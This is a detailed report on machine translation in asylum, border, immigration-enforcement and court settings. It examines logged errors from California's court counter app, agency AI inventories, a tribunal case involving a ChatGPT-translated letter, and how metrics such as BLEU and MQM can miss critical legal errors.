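Muhammed Yaseen, who works on the group's Afghan team, told Rest of World that the translation tools he tested also could not translate some Dari words for relatives or some military ranks. Ranks matter to Afghans who served alongside American forces, because that service may be the reason the Taliban would harm them. If the software gets the rank wrong, the applicant may seem not to know his own job.

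### The 40% estimate

According to Context, Koren said a translator had estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. This figure appears often in the reporting, but it is one person's estimate, passed on by an advocacy group, and nobody has published the cases behind it.

A few months earlier, Yaseen had used the figure differently. He told Rest of World that "if we rely on machines", he expected at least 40% of decisions on asylum applications to be incorrect, and the group's own post has the same conditional wording. Yaseen was predicting wrong decisions, whereas Koren's 40% is the share of past cases with translation problems, many of which might never affect a decision. Koren was probably passing on Yaseen's estimate, in which case Koren's version presents a forecast as something like a measurement.

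Even a careful count of those cases would not give a general error rate. People bring their files to a crisis translation group when something has gone wrong or when they don't know the language well enough, so bad translations should be more common there than among all applicants. The group says its Afghan team had translated 900 cases by 2023, but it doesn't say how many had already been machine-translated.

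### Apps at the American border

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has had its own translation app, CBP Translate, built on Google's commercial translation service, according to *Machine Translation at the Border*, a summary of the Guardian's reporting by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs CBP, had promised human translators for asylum seekers with limited English but did not always provide them. In 2024, a CBP official told FedScoop, a news site on government technology, that agents also used the public Google Translate app, by voice and text, with people entering and leaving the country.

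CBP One was a different app, although Futurism confused the two. Asylum seekers mainly used it to book appointments at the southern border. By mid-2023, people who arrived without an appointment were presumed ineligible for asylum unless they qualified for an exception, such as being unable to use the app because of a language barrier. CBP offered the app in English, Spanish and Haitian Creole.

*CBP One's obscene language errors create more barriers for asylum seekers*, an article from Respond Crisis Translation by Lorenzo, Wagner and colleagues, found that the app's Haitian Creole was poor. The app translated "Customs" in "Customs and Border Protection" as *koutim*, which means social customs or traditions, instead of *ladwan*. A factsheet about the app had no spaces between the words, and the Russian factsheet was unreadable too. Users had to answer several questions in English or Spanish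 before they could reach the Creole version.

Screenshots document the errors, but their cause is inferred. *Koutim* is the sort of mistake software makes when it translates a word without its context, though a careless human could make it too. The missing spaces look more like a layout or export fault. Lorenzo and colleagues say only that CBP had "likely" used machine translation in the app, but Lorenzo said on PBS News Hour that the Creole was wrong because CBP used only machine translation.

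The Trump administration stopped using CBP One for asylum seekers in January 2025 and cancelled about 30,000 appointments, according to the American Immigration Council's *CBP One* (2025). DHS has since renamed the app, according to its *Privacy Impact Assessment for CBP Link* (2025). Unlike the "we" error, which misreported what a person said, a bad translation in a booking app could keep a person from reaching an interview.

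### Reading refugees' social media

USCIS has used translation software to read foreign-language social media posts by people who were not present. An internal manual told officers that a free online service was the most efficient way to do this, and it gave step-by-step instructions for Google Translate. A refugee organisation obtained the manual through a records request, and ProPublica's *Google Says Google Translate Can’t Replace Human Translators* made it public in 2019.

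The manual covered only the spouses and children of people who already had refugee status. The United States admitted 1,679 of them in 2017, about 3% of all refugees admitted. Later articles made the practice sound broader. Rest of World described the instructions as applying to asylum applicants, and Futurism wrote that officials had been told to use such tools to talk to people they detained. ProPublica could not establish whether officers followed the same procedure for other refugees.

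To see what officers might be reading, ProPublica asked language professors to put casual tweets through Google Translate. In one Urdu tweet, the writer recalled being spanked a lot and getting a lot of love from their parents. Google produced "The beating is too big and the love is too windy." In a Persian joke about Iranian officials with children in America, the question "Whose child lives in America?" became "When will you taste America?" The professors chose difficult material and used the 2019 version of Google Translate, so these examples are weak evidence of how often the software fails now.

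USCIS had already concluded in a draft review of one of its own pilot programmes that automatic translation "was not sufficient" for social media. In a separate review of two cases with possibly damaging Arabic posts, it found that officers needed a native speaker who knew the region. The manual still left each officer to decide when to ask for an expert, and an officer who can't read Arabic has little basis for that decision. USCIS said that it would not refuse a refugee on social media information alone, but a mistranslated joke could still prompt suspicion and further questions.

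The practice has continued with newer tools. DHS's 2024 inventory of AI systems listed Babel, a CBP tool that uses AI to translate travellers' social media, according to Immigration Impact, a site that covers immigration policy.

### Translation in ICE interviews

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports people, has moved from translating posts to translating interviews. In July 2026, DHS updated its AI inventory and listed ICE's "Real-Time Language Translation Services", developed with Microsoft Azure, as deployed, with a start date of June 2025. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), Tom Bowman, a policy lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, pointed out that ICE had used the tool in immigration interviews for a year before DHS disclosed this in its public inventory. Bowman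 nonetheless praised the entry for naming the vendor, the risks and the steps ICE had taken to reduce them.

DHS now classes the tool as "high-impact", a label for systems whose output can be a principal basis for decisions that affect rights or safety. Just Security, a law and policy site, reported that DHS had earlier not considered the tool to affect rights, apparently in part because ICE would not use it "alone" for vital materials. The site objected that agents would probably use it to explain rights and deadlines, and that a person who misses a deadline can lose a right without ever seeing a vital document. The reclassification suggests that the objection was sound.

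None of this shows how accurate the tool is. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that DHS included performance information for only 16% of the systems it bought from contractors. Without error rates by language, outsiders cannot tell whether the Azure tool works as well for Mam, a Mayan language, as for Spanish.

ICE's plans for officers in the field are less clear. In August 2025, it told reporters that it had bought "robust translation services" to replace a five-week Spanish course for recruits, but two DHS officials said in November that it had not yet done so, according to NBC News' *ICE has not yet purchased translation technology promised for new agents* (2025). The interview tool had supposedly been running since June, so it was probably a separate project. ICE's 2026 budget plans also include $1.4 million for AI in a mobile translation app, according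 to GovWin IQ's *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding*.

ICE (2025) reported spending $4.5 million on interpreters, translators and transcription in the 2024 financial year, and its deportation staff used the telephone interpreting line 13% more than the year before. These figures predate the translation tool's launch, so they can't show whether it has replaced any interpreters.

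### Austria and the United Kingdom

*Navigating Technologies in Asylum Procedures in Austria* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) describes a year-long project to map AI in the Austrian asylum system, based partly on information requested from the government. Austrian authorities reported using DeepL for country-of-origin information, the background reports that officials use to judge whether a claim is plausible. The Interior Ministry said that its asylum office also used chatbots and search tools, including Copilot and Perplexity, for research and draft translations.

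A mistranslated country report could affect more applicants than a mistranslated claim, because officials may consult it in many cases. One wrong sentence about which militia controls a town could make a whole series of truthful applicants seem mistaken. But a lawyer can usually find the published original and check it, while there may be no other record of an applicant's own words.

EU law guarantees human interpretation in the personal interview, but this guarantee does not cover earlier encounters. In focus groups, refugee organisations told the Austrian researchers that border guards and officers of Frontex, the EU's border agency, used automated translation with people on the move. The EUAA has promoted automated translation at registration as a way to shorten face-to-face time.

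The British Home Office uses AI on asylum claims, but neither of the two publicly known tools translates. One summarises interview transcripts for the official who decides the claim, and the other searches policy documents. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, found that officials did not tell claimants about the tools and that experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. The Home Office checked 203 summaries and 45 failed, according to Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026).

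When a claimant has spoken through an interpreter, the summary rewords a statement that has already been translated. The claimant can correct the interview record but never sees the summary. Illingworth also found neither tool on the government's public register of algorithms, so the absence of a translation tool from the register would be weak evidence that none is in use. Rest of World reported that The Big Word, a British translation company that promotes machine translation, names the Ministry of Justice as a client, but the ministry could be buying only human language services.

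### A witness letter translated by ChatGPT

The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the Home Office's refusals of asylum, dealt openly with machine-translated evidence in *AA v SOSHD* (Secretary of State for the Home Department), decided on 5 October 2026. A witness known as YR had written a letter saying that he and the appellant had been politically active together in Egypt, and that the appellant was one of the "distinguished members" of the Muslim Brotherhood. A barrister's commentary, also titled *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026), quotes the relevant paragraphs.

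YR first told Judge CJ Williams that he had written the letter with someone's help and that his daughter had translated it. The judge had noticed an odd sentence at the end, offering to turn the letter into a formal affidavit or give it "more neutral wording", and asked whether he had used AI. YR then said he had written the letter in Arabic himself, used ChatGPT to translate it into English, and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. The judge thought it unfortunate that the appellant's solicitors had filed the letter without spotting the sentence.

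AI had been used only to translate the letter, and a person had been involved. Mr Lack challenged YR's evidence on other grounds, but neither he nor anyone else argued that the letter deserved less weight because of the translation. The tribunal therefore did not need to decide whether it did, and First-tier decisions do not bind other judges in any case.

The daughter's check deserved more scrutiny than it got. She was not a qualified translator, and she missed, or at least left in place, a whole sentence that was plainly not part of her father's letter. The offer of "more neutral wording" also raises the possibility that ChatGPT had done more than translate. Mr Lack objected that YR's evidence went further than the appellant's own account of his involvement. Translating a mild Arabic adjective as a stronger English one could produce that kind of gap. The paragraphs Lee quotes contain no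 comparison of "distinguished" with the Arabic word.

YR was there, so the judge could ask him how he had produced the letter. Decisions that discuss machine translation this openly seem to be rare, perhaps because most translations don't contain evidence as clear as the chatbot's offer of further help at the end of this one.

### How the mistakes came to light

Respond Crisis Translation says the applicants in the "we" and "mi jefe" cases won only after its human translators stepped in. Someone refused over the same kind of error who never met such a translator would probably not know about the error, so the published cases are almost certainly a small part of the total. They also come overwhelmingly from one organisation, which refuses to use machine translation and has strong reason to publicise the technology's failures, but no comparable reason to collect applications that an app translated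 well enough.

Asylum files are confidential because publicity could endanger the applicant or relatives at home, so outsiders must rely on press interviews and short summaries. These make it believable that a wrong pronoun or a literal translation has led to initial refusals, and they explain how, but they don't show how often this happens. Rest of World found it difficult to say how common machine translation was in the American immigration system. A figure given on PBS News Hour put pending asylum applications at 1.6 million in December 2022, but an unknown number of those involved no translation software.

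An immigration agency could use its own archives to get a much better estimate of how often translation errors cause the inconsistencies cited in refusals. It could take a random sample of these refusals and pay qualified translators to compare the English with what the applicant originally wrote or said. The study would miss every case in which the applicant typed into an app and kept only the English.

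## Records of translation software in use at courts

Translations made on phones at the roadside or for asylum forms seldom come with a record of the words entered into the software. An app that California courts used at their public counters did keep a text log. For each message, it recorded the time, the two languages, whether the clerk or the visitor sent it, whether it was spoken or typed, the words as the software recognised them, and the translation. Parts of the log are now public, so anyone who reads both languages can see where a conversation went wrong.

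### How California chose its app

In 2017 a California commission recommended trying translation software at court counters and self-help centres, where people without lawyers get help with forms. The commission thought the software was not yet accurate enough for hearings or trials, but hoped it could replace telephone interpreters, who cost courts between $0.99 and $1.99 a minute. The Judicial Council of California, which sets policy for the state's courts, then had a working group test products from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft on scripted conversations in English and Spanish. The council's *Voice-to-Text Language Services Outside the Courtroom* (2020) describes the tests.

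Testers gave each product a score from 0 to 5. Google scored highest, averaging 3.8 for speech recognition (tied with Amazon) and 4.0 for translation. On the speech scale, 4 meant that the software had recognised every word, so Google and Amazon both averaged slightly below that. The translation score overstates how well the software would perform at a real counter, where the engine has to translate whatever the speech recognition produces, because the testers passed on only perfect transcriptions. The scale was designed for testers who might have no experience of judging translations, and the group chose not to apply courtroom standards because no standard existed for counters.

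The group recommended a pilot in English and Spanish only. By June 2025 the app, called the CA Courts Translator, covered more than 130 languages and dialects, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Notice and Agenda of Open Meeting* (2025). It used a customisable Google engine for Spanish and ordinary Google Translate for the other languages.

According to the council's papers, the app launched in July 2021 and was used in 28 courts. Its critics say it ran from about 2020 in at least 32 courts. The council's date looks right, since the working group didn't report until October 2020 and the earliest published log entries are from August 2021. The number of courts probably changed over time. The service ended on 24 April 2026, according to the notice on California Courts' *CA Courts Translator* page.

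### How the logs became public

In December 2023, legal aid advocates began asking the Judicial Council and 13 county courts for administrative records, including records of the app. They first reported their findings in August 2026, in two sets of comments to a council committee. The second set, California Rural Legal Assistance's *Language Access in California Courts* (2026), includes pages from the raw log and compares some of the app's output with versions by qualified human translators. Thirty-five organisations backed it, according to California Rural Legal Assistance's *Advocates warn about California courts testing unproven technologies on vulnerable residents* (2026), and they wanted the council to suspend automated translation.

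The advocates' commentary focuses on the worst line of each conversation. The attached log pages often include what happened next, and in several cases the clerk and the visitor resolved the problem.

### "DUI" and "IUD"

A Spanish-speaking visitor needed the final paperwork from a drink-driving case, known in California as a DUI ("driving under the influence"). The speech recognition software wrote *DIU*, the Spanish abbreviation for an intrauterine contraceptive device, which the translation engine correctly translated as "IUD". The clerk read that the visitor had an IUD and a lawyer who was "asking for an end to the paperwork due to paperwork".

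The clerk asked what paperwork the visitor meant, and whether the case was new or old. The visitor explained that they needed the document to prove they had paid, because they were getting their immigration papers. The software recognized the speech well enough but translated "getting their papers" as being "in the process of paperwork", which lost the reference to immigration. The clerk asked whether the visitor wanted copies of their records and said the court had no new case for them. The visitor probably left thinking the court had nothing to give them, though it may well have had the DUI record they wanted.

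In December 2021 another visitor typed the same abbreviation the way it sounds to a Spanish speaker, *diguay*. The translation engine couldn't translate the word and left it unchanged, so the clerk never learned why this visitor couldn't get a driving licence for another three months, and asked for the licence by a certain date.

The software garbled the deadline as "1:17 this date", and the advocates suggest that the visitor may have misunderstood it. That seems unlikely, because when the clerk repeated the request, the visitor answered that they would try to have it by that date. The more serious problem is that the visitor apparently agreed to a deadline they could not meet, and the clerk did not know this.

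### "Sting the judge to reduce a fever"

In January 2022, a visitor whose fine had risen to $700 asked for a payment plan. The clerk tried to explain a form for asking a judge to reduce or cancel a fine. Speech recognition transcribed part of the clerk's English as "Sting the judge to reduce a fever", and the translation engine translated this faithfully as *Picar al juez para bajar la fiebre*.

The advocates call the instructions incomprehensible, which is true of that message. But eighteen seconds later the clerk tried again, and the software correctly translated "ask the judge to reduce the fine" into Spanish, so the visitor probably learned that they could ask for a lower fine.

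Less striking mistakes in the same conversation went uncorrected. The software had earlier mistaken "form" for "phone", so in Spanish the clerk appeared to offer the visitor a telephone to fill in and promise that it would reduce the fine. The clerk also seems to have listed cancelling the late fee among the things to ask the judge for, but the translation instructed the visitor to cancel it. Someone who believed both messages could have left thinking that the reduction was certain.

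The log contains many small errors of this kind. One visitor said that they had not paid a ticket on time because they thought it was a warning. The speech recognition left the accents off the Spanish verbs, which turned "I did not pay it" into a command, and the clerk read "do not pay it on time". Another visitor was asked whether they wanted the judge to know something, and their reply came out as "I want Thursday for that" because the software transcribed *juez* (judge) as *jueves* (Thursday). When a clerk said "Bring the paper", the software translated "paper" as *periódico* (newspaper).

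### "No contest" and "no competition"

In November 2023 a clerk told a visitor that a traffic ticket would cost less if they pleaded no contest, which means accepting the penalty without admitting guilt. The speech recognition produced "It's a plea offer means no contest", which is clumsy but contains the right words. The software translated this as *Significa que no hay competencia* ("It means there is no competition"), leaving out the plea offer. The human translator wrote *Es una oferta para declararse sin impugnar los cargos*, an offer to plead without contesting the charges.

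This error is arguably worse than the fever one, because the Spanish is fluent and the clerk's English looked fine on the screen, so neither person had much reason to suspect a mistake. *Competencia* can also mean a court's jurisdiction, and a visitor who knew that sense might have thought the court had no power over the ticket. More likely, the visitor understood that the ticket would cost less but not that they would be entering a plea, which normally leads to a conviction.

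### The Punjabi speaker's money

In October 2021, a clerk gave a figure of $2,000 to a Punjabi speaker who had come about divorce papers. The software translated the visitor's answer as "I have so much money", but according to the advocates it should have been "I do not have so much money". The translation step probably dropped the negative, assuming the human translator worked from the recognised Punjabi text and found the negative there.

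The clerk replied "Not much money", which may have been meant to correct the odd sentence or to comment on the price, and then asked how the visitor wanted to pay. That question presumably alerted the visitor that something was wrong. Thirty-four seconds after the first answer, the app produced "I have no money", followed by a request for help. The clerk understood the problem by then, but next asked whether the papers were for immigration. The published log contains no offer of a fee waiver, so the visitor may have left still thinking they had to find $2,000.

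Minutes before this conversation, someone on the court side tried to say "No community debts" to a Punjabi speaker. Community debts are debts a married couple owe together. The software transcribed the last word as "deaths", "deps", "deck" and "deaths" again before producing "debt" on the fifth attempt.

### "Si me hace algo"

In September 2021 a visitor came for the result of a restraining order request. The clerk said that the judge had refused the request because it was on the wrong forms, and that the visitor could not file a new one until the next day. The visitor was afraid of what the other person might do to them and answered, *Pero tendré miedo si me hace algo*.

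The app's English translation was "But I'll be scared If you do something to me." The speech recognition had worked, but the translation failed because *hace* can go with "he", "she" or a polite "you", and Spanish speakers usually leave the pronoun out. English needs one, and the engine supplied "you", so the visitor seemed to be afraid of the clerk. A human interpreter would have known from the conversation who the visitor meant, or asked.

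The clerk seems to have understood anyway, because the reply was to contact law enforcement, which the app translated correctly. The visitor probably left with the right advice. The planners could have foreseen this problem, since their own test scripts for the Judicial Council of California had translations such as "you (he) can ask for an order", with the alternative pronoun in brackets.

A clerk using a translation app to help an Arabic speaker with a restraining order asked for the name of the person "getting the restraining order phone number and address". Because there was no comma after "order", the app translated this as a request for the name of the person who receives the phone number. Earlier in the conversation, the clerk had used the app to ask how many yards away a man should stay and when the police had come.

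### The conversation that ended in 85 seconds

Absurd output gives people a reason to try again, but this did not help one visitor in August 2021. The visitor's first words appeared as "Honda navi" in both languages, and the app translated the next message, "No vivos handanovic", as "Not alive handanovic". The clerk said they did not understand. When the visitor asked why, the clerk answered, "Because you don't make sense." The visitor asked why again, and the clerk said, "We're done."

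The advocates think the software had probably misidentified the visitor's language, but it recognised *porque señora*, so the visitor spoke at least some Spanish. Honda makes a small motorcycle called the Navi, and Handanović is a well-known goalkeeper, so the speech recognition may have fitted familiar names to sounds it couldn't identify. The clerk blamed the visitor for the software's words, and the conversation ended 85 seconds after the first message.

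### What court staff thought of the app

The released records include a staff survey with 18 responses. The typical score for quality and accuracy was 7 or 8, apparently out of 10. One of the two perfect scores came from an office in Kings County that had not yet used the app. Seven people who had used it said they had needed a human interpreter to answer a legal question.

Their comments are more useful than the scores. Staff in Lassen County found that the app often misrecognized visitors' speech and that typing worked much better. In San Joaquin, the app picked up the voices of other clerks. A respondent in Orange County thought visitors would find Google Translate on their own phones easier to use. A clerk who speaks only English cannot tell whether the visitor got a good translation, so the ratings mostly reflect the half of each conversation that was translated into English.

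The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that advises American courts, then reviewed the app as part of a contract to develop staff training. It surveyed the 28 participating courts and heard from 15 people at 11 of them, held focus groups with five courts and visited three. The findings, which it presented in June 2025, were mixed. Court staff agreed that the app worked well for short, simple exchanges, and they liked being able to help someone at once when no bilingual colleague was there. The centre found that it had trouble with

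- longer messages
- legal terminology
- more than one issue or person
- a lot of back and forth
- transcribing what the public said.

That rules out most of what people go to a court counter for. Directions to a courtroom would be fine, but a question about a restraining order would not, for at least two reasons. As the centre presented the council's guidance, staff were to use the app only when no other language help was reasonably available, and the council did not recommend it for complex legal interactions. According to the logs, clerks used it for divorces and restraining orders within the first few months, and to explain a plea offer in 2023.

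The centre did not measure how often the app was wrong. It recommended training, and staff got six modules and a tip sheet, while the public got videos in several languages. The Judicial Council of California's *Notice and Agenda of Open Electronic Meeting* (2025) listed this work as complete in October 2025, more than four years after the launch and about six months before the app closed.

### The alternative at the counter

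A qualified interpreter is a fair standard for judging the app, but many visitors would not have had one. The advocates' own letter describes self-help staff in Pasadena turning people away when no bilingual colleague was available, and a notice on a San Benito County website that people should bring their own interpreter. In Yuba County, a court office gave a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence restraining order forms in English and told her to fill them in with Google Translate. Speaking with a clerk through an app might have been better for her than that.

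Many courts did have telephone interpreters, though. *Plan to expand AI translation at courthouses halted after advocates find fault* (Sleap, 2026) reports that the San Diego court used the app only about once a month from 2022 until spring 2026, and that its clerks preferred the telephone service. The clerks said the app struggled with fast speakers and was sometimes delayed by software updates. San Diego also said the app was unavailable in Mandarin, although staff in Alameda County had named Mandarin as one of its better languages. The courts may have had different versions or settings.

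The Judicial Council had planned to bring AI translation to court counters across the state. In October 2026 it cancelled the plan, saying the service's accuracy and efficiency needed review.

### Orange County's translated court reports

*Court Application for Translation (CAT)* (Sanchez and Howard, 2025) describes a web application that the Superior Court in Orange County built on a large language model to translate documents into Spanish and Vietnamese. The court supplied it with glossaries from the Judicial Council, certified translators and court interpreters, as well as existing translated forms and notices. The court's two senior managers responsible for operations and technology described the system at an Arizona conference in September 2025.

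The National Center for State Courts' *Navigating AI in court translation* instead describes a customised version of Microsoft's Azure translator. The court apparently started with Azure and moved to the language model after comparing the two. It hired certified translators and interpreters for quality control, tracked errors and put disclaimers on translated documents.

The court tested quality in three ways:

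1. It calculated BLEU scores, which measure how far a translation's wording overlaps with a human version. On a scale of 0 to 100, Azure scored 66.21 in Spanish and 63.71 in Vietnamese.
2. It had a language model compare 400 translated items with the Judicial Council's official translations, on a scale of 1 to 5. In Spanish, the new system averaged 3.85 and Azure 3.58.
3. A certified Spanish translator scored both systems without knowing which was which. The new one averaged 3.75 and Azure 2.80, again out of 5.

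The third test measured fluency, on a scale from "Incoherent" to "Fluent and Natural", so a fluent sentence that reported the wrong parent hitting a child could get full marks. The second test took meaning into account, but a machine did the marking. For Vietnamese, the court reported only the BLEU score.

The system was first used for brochures, public information and video scripts. Staff had to fix grammar, and found that the system lost context and needed to do better on longer documents. It was next used for reports in juvenile dependency cases, in which a court decides whether to remove a child from parents accused of abuse or neglect. These reports can run to more than 75 pages, and interpreters had been translating them aloud, which took hours.

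The court planned to start in mid-September 2025 with one courtroom and only the detention report, which deals with whether the child should be temporarily kept from the parents. After what managers called an "interpreter crisis", it instead introduced the system on 21 August in every dependency courtroom, for every report, and announced this on a slide titled "Crisis Brings Opportunity".

A written translation helps parents, who can reread it and show it to someone else, and lawyers can compare it with the English. But parents can lose their children in these cases, and the court dropped the small pilot that might have uncovered problems. The lessons it listed afterwards included page limits, capacity limits and "Critical Testing".

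It is also unclear how much human checking the reports get. The State Justice Institute's *Navigating AI in Court Translation* says that combining software with certified reviewers improves accuracy, lowers costs and speeds up cases, but it gives no figures. The managers' slides describe quality checks during development but don't mention a translator reading each report before a parent relies on it. Checking 75 pages properly would take much of the time the court was trying to save. Spulak, who wrote the 2025 guide for state courts and spoke at the same webinar as an Orange County official, said that AI translation needs human review.

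The court's third phase would cover other documents, including their translation into English. A translation error could change what the judge reads as a party's own evidence.

### Translation software in hearings and judgments

California designed its counter app for use outside the courtroom, but in the staff survey the respondent from San Benito County listed the courtroom among the places it was used, "for emergency use only". The court tried a live interpreter first, then a telephone line, and used the app "as a last resort". The survey does not identify any particular hearing, so it is unclear whether a judge took testimony through the app or used it only to postpone a case until an interpreter could come.

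Translating judgments is less risky because the court has already decided the case and a lawyer can check a doubtful passage against the original. In 2019 the Supreme Court of India introduced SUVAS, software trained on legal text, to translate its English judgments into Hindi and other Indian languages.

Ireland's Courts Service was considering AI translators to save money, Murphy reported in *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money* (2026). The service spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting. Much of the saving would presumably have to come from interpreting, which the Californian commission thought too difficult for software in 2017.

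### Why the Californian logs give no error rate

The advocates chose their examples to show that the app was failing, and did not say how many messages they had read to find them. Counting lines in the log would not give a reliable error rate either. Some messages appear twice, and on one page a conversation in Arabic alternates with one in Chinese, probably from a neighbouring window. A run of messages in Lao looks like somebody trying out the app. It includes "I want to eat my knees" (the Lao words for rice and knee differ mainly in tone) and "Tour Thailand".

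The log also preserves the recognised words but not the sound. "Sting the judge" is obviously wrong, but if the software transcribed "the thirteenth" as "the thirtieth", both the text and its translation would look normal, and even a bilingual reader would miss the error. Human translators working from the log will therefore find translation errors more reliably than recognition errors.

Nobody traced what happened to the visitors afterwards. California Rural Legal Assistance said that errors like these make people miss court dates and filing deadlines, which is plausible, but its letter doesn't connect any of the published conversations to a missed date or a lost case. Outsiders can't make that connection because the courts blacked out names before releasing the logs, but the courts might be able to where a visitor gave a name or case number.

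Some of the work may already have been done for Spanish. The June 2025 papers from the Judicial Council of California state that an expert reviewed all of the app's Spanish messages to help improve the app, although the advocates say only some were reviewed. The papers do not report how many errors the expert found.

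## Tests of accuracy on written legal text

The Californian court logs contain no usable error rate, but a controlled test can produce one. Researchers choose documents, run them through one or more translation systems, and have people or software score the results. Written text suits this method because every system can translate the same words and a grader can take time to compare each version with the original.

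The resulting rate depends heavily on how the graders score, and some common methods hardly register the errors that matter most in law.

### Automatic scores

Most automatic scores compare the software's output with a reference, which is a human translation of the same text. The best known is BLEU, which Orange County's court used on its own software. It looks at the single words in the output, and at the runs of two, three and four words, and finds what proportion of each also appears in the reference. If those four proportions are *p*₁ to *p*₄, then

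BLEU = 100 × *B* × ⁴√(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄).

*B* is a penalty for translations that are too short. If the reference has *r* words and the output has *c*, *B* equals 1 when *c* ≥ *r* and exp(1 − *r*/*c*) when *c* < *r*.

Suppose the English is "You do not have to answer their questions" and the reference is *No tiene que contestar sus preguntas*. One engine drops the first word and produces *Tiene que contestar sus preguntas*, which means "You have to answer their questions". Every word and run of words in this output appears in the reference, so it loses points only for having five words instead of six, and scores 82 out of 100 (ignoring capital letters). Another engine produces *No está obligado a responder a sus preguntas*, "You are not obliged to answer their questions". This translation is correct but scores 0, because only three of its eight words match the reference and no run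 of three words does.

Developers calculate BLEU over hundreds or thousands of sentences, so chance differences in wording partly cancel out. The score can then show which of two engines usually stays closer to the wording of the human translation. But omitting "not" still lowers the score only slightly, because it counts as one word among many.

*From Zero to Production* (2022), an evaluation of translation between Ukrainian and the Baltic languages for refugees, also used two alternatives. TER is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the length of the reference. The missing *no* counts as one edit and the correct paraphrase as five, so TER also ranks the wrong translation above the correct one. chrF compares runs of characters, so a word with the wrong ending still gets partial credit. This suits languages with many word endings, but sometimes the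 ending is the whole error. The Dari letter that turns "I went" into "we went", for example, would barely change the chrF score.

Researchers now often use language models for grading. A model can assess meaning as well as wording, but it may give higher scores to models from its own family. In *LaoBench* (2025), a test of language models in Lao, Qwen3-Max scored 52.8 with a Qwen model as grader and 45.2 with a Gemini model. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 48.9 with the Qwen grader and 54.2 with the Gemini one, so changing the grader reversed their ranking.

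### Human grading, with a worked example

Human graders may simply rate each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and adequacy. A more careful method is error annotation, usually under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The annotator marks each error and gives it a category, such as grammar or mistranslation, and a severity. In a common version, a minor error costs 1 penalty point, a major error 5 and a critical error 25. The overall score is then

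Score = 100 × (1 − penalty points ÷ number of words).

Here is an invented rights notice of 80 words:

> The police want to ask you about a theft. You do not have to answer their questions. You may speak to a lawyer before the interview. The lawyer will not cost you anything. You may ask for an interpreter at any time. We will make a sound recording of the interview. You may ask for a copy of the recording. You may stop for a break. Tell us if you need medicine. Sign below when you have read this notice.

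A hypothetical Spanish translation has one small grammatical slip in each of four sentences. It also omits the *no* from the second sentence, which then means that the suspect has to answer. It has no other errors.

A grader who rates each sentence for adequacy might give five of them a 5, the four clumsy ones a 4 and the false one a 1. The average is 4.2 out of 5, which sounds good. Under MQM, the four minor errors and one critical error add up to 29 penalty points, and the notice scores 64, which looks alarming. If the same 80 words appear in an 800-word leaflet with no other mistakes, the score rises to 96, although the suspect reads the same false sentence. The score also depends on the annotator's judgement. The short notice scores 89 if the annotator calls the missing *no* a major error instead of a critical one.

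A pass/fail rule avoids this problem. One proposal in the *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* is to call a translation publishable only if it has no major or critical errors. The rights notice would fail at either length if someone noticed the missing word.

### Errors that matter in law

For legal purposes, it is more useful to sort errors by how they change the facts or the person's choices than by a general scheme, which can class both a dropped "not" and a misnamed vegetable as mistranslation. Two of the examples below come from Cristina Llop, a legal expert who reviewed live translations between legal staff and the people they were helping. The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI, Machine Translation, and Access to Justice* summarises Llop's findings. The other examples are invented.

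| Type of error | Original | Faulty translation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "I was not a member of the party." | "I was a member of the party." | An applicant appears to admit membership. |
| Modality (may or must) | "You may bring a lawyer." | "You must bring a lawyer." | Someone who can't afford a lawyer stays away. |
| Who did what to whom | "My cousin reported the officer." | "The officer reported my cousin." | A complainant becomes a suspect. |
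| Pronoun and number | *Me maltrata* (she mistreats me) | "He mistreats me." | A court looks for the wrong abuser. |
| Names and dates | "Arrested on 3/4/2022" (3 April) | "Arrested on March 4, 2022" | The form conflicts with the interview. |
| Legal term with an everyday sense | "trial" | "test" | A defendant does not know what the hearing is for. |
| Omission | "You may appeal within 15 days." | "You may appeal." | The person misses the deadline. |
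| Invented content | "They took me to a police station." | "They took me to a police station in Kabul." | An official finds a contradiction about the place. |

Of these faulty translations, only "test" is likely to look odd to someone who has not seen the original.

A court can give translation software a glossary of legal terms, but Llop found that this created new errors. After someone added an entry for "address" in the sense of a mailing address, the software applied it to "What issue do you want to address?" An entry for "will", the legal document, interfered with ordinary sentences such as "I will send you this form". Llop's team also trained an engine on more than 8,000 pairs of legal sentences that experts had translated. Quality improved, but the engine began writing "petition" where the right word was "form". It also still failed to track who was being discussed from one message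 to the next, and might call someone's wife "he". A glossary could not have prevented that error or the omission of a "not".

### Government documents and contracts

The most relevant recent test, *Machine translation for language access in government settings*, used vital documents, meaning those people need to use a public service or protect a right. Twenty-seven professional translators translated from English into Spanish from scratch, corrected machine output, and evaluated quality under an adapted version of MQM. Software recorded their keystrokes and times.

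GPT-4 had a higher overall quality score than the dedicated engines, DeepL and Google Translate. Corrected machine output was about as good as human translation and took the translators significantly less time. This result is encouraging for an agency with a translation department but much less relevant to an officer with a phone, because it depends on professionals correcting the output. A translation can also have a good overall score and still contain a critical error, as in the rights notice above. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may well do better.

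*A Comparative Study of Accuracy in Human vs. AI Translation* (Altakhaineh, Alghathian and Jarrah, 2025) tested GPT-4 on 20,000 words of English contracts and agreements of the kinds that come before Jordanian courts. The study compared GPT-4's Arabic translations with those of certified translators and concluded that the human translations were much better in terminology, clarity and legal form.

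The examples are more convincing than the comparison. One contract excused a party that failed to perform because of circumstances "beyond its reasonable control". GPT-4 left out "reasonable", which removes a limit on the excuse. In another clause it omitted "but not limited to" from "including but not limited to loss of profits", so a court might read a list of examples as complete. It also turned "heirs and assigns" into "heirs and guardians". Assigns are people to whom someone has transferred a right, so the error changes who can claim under the document.

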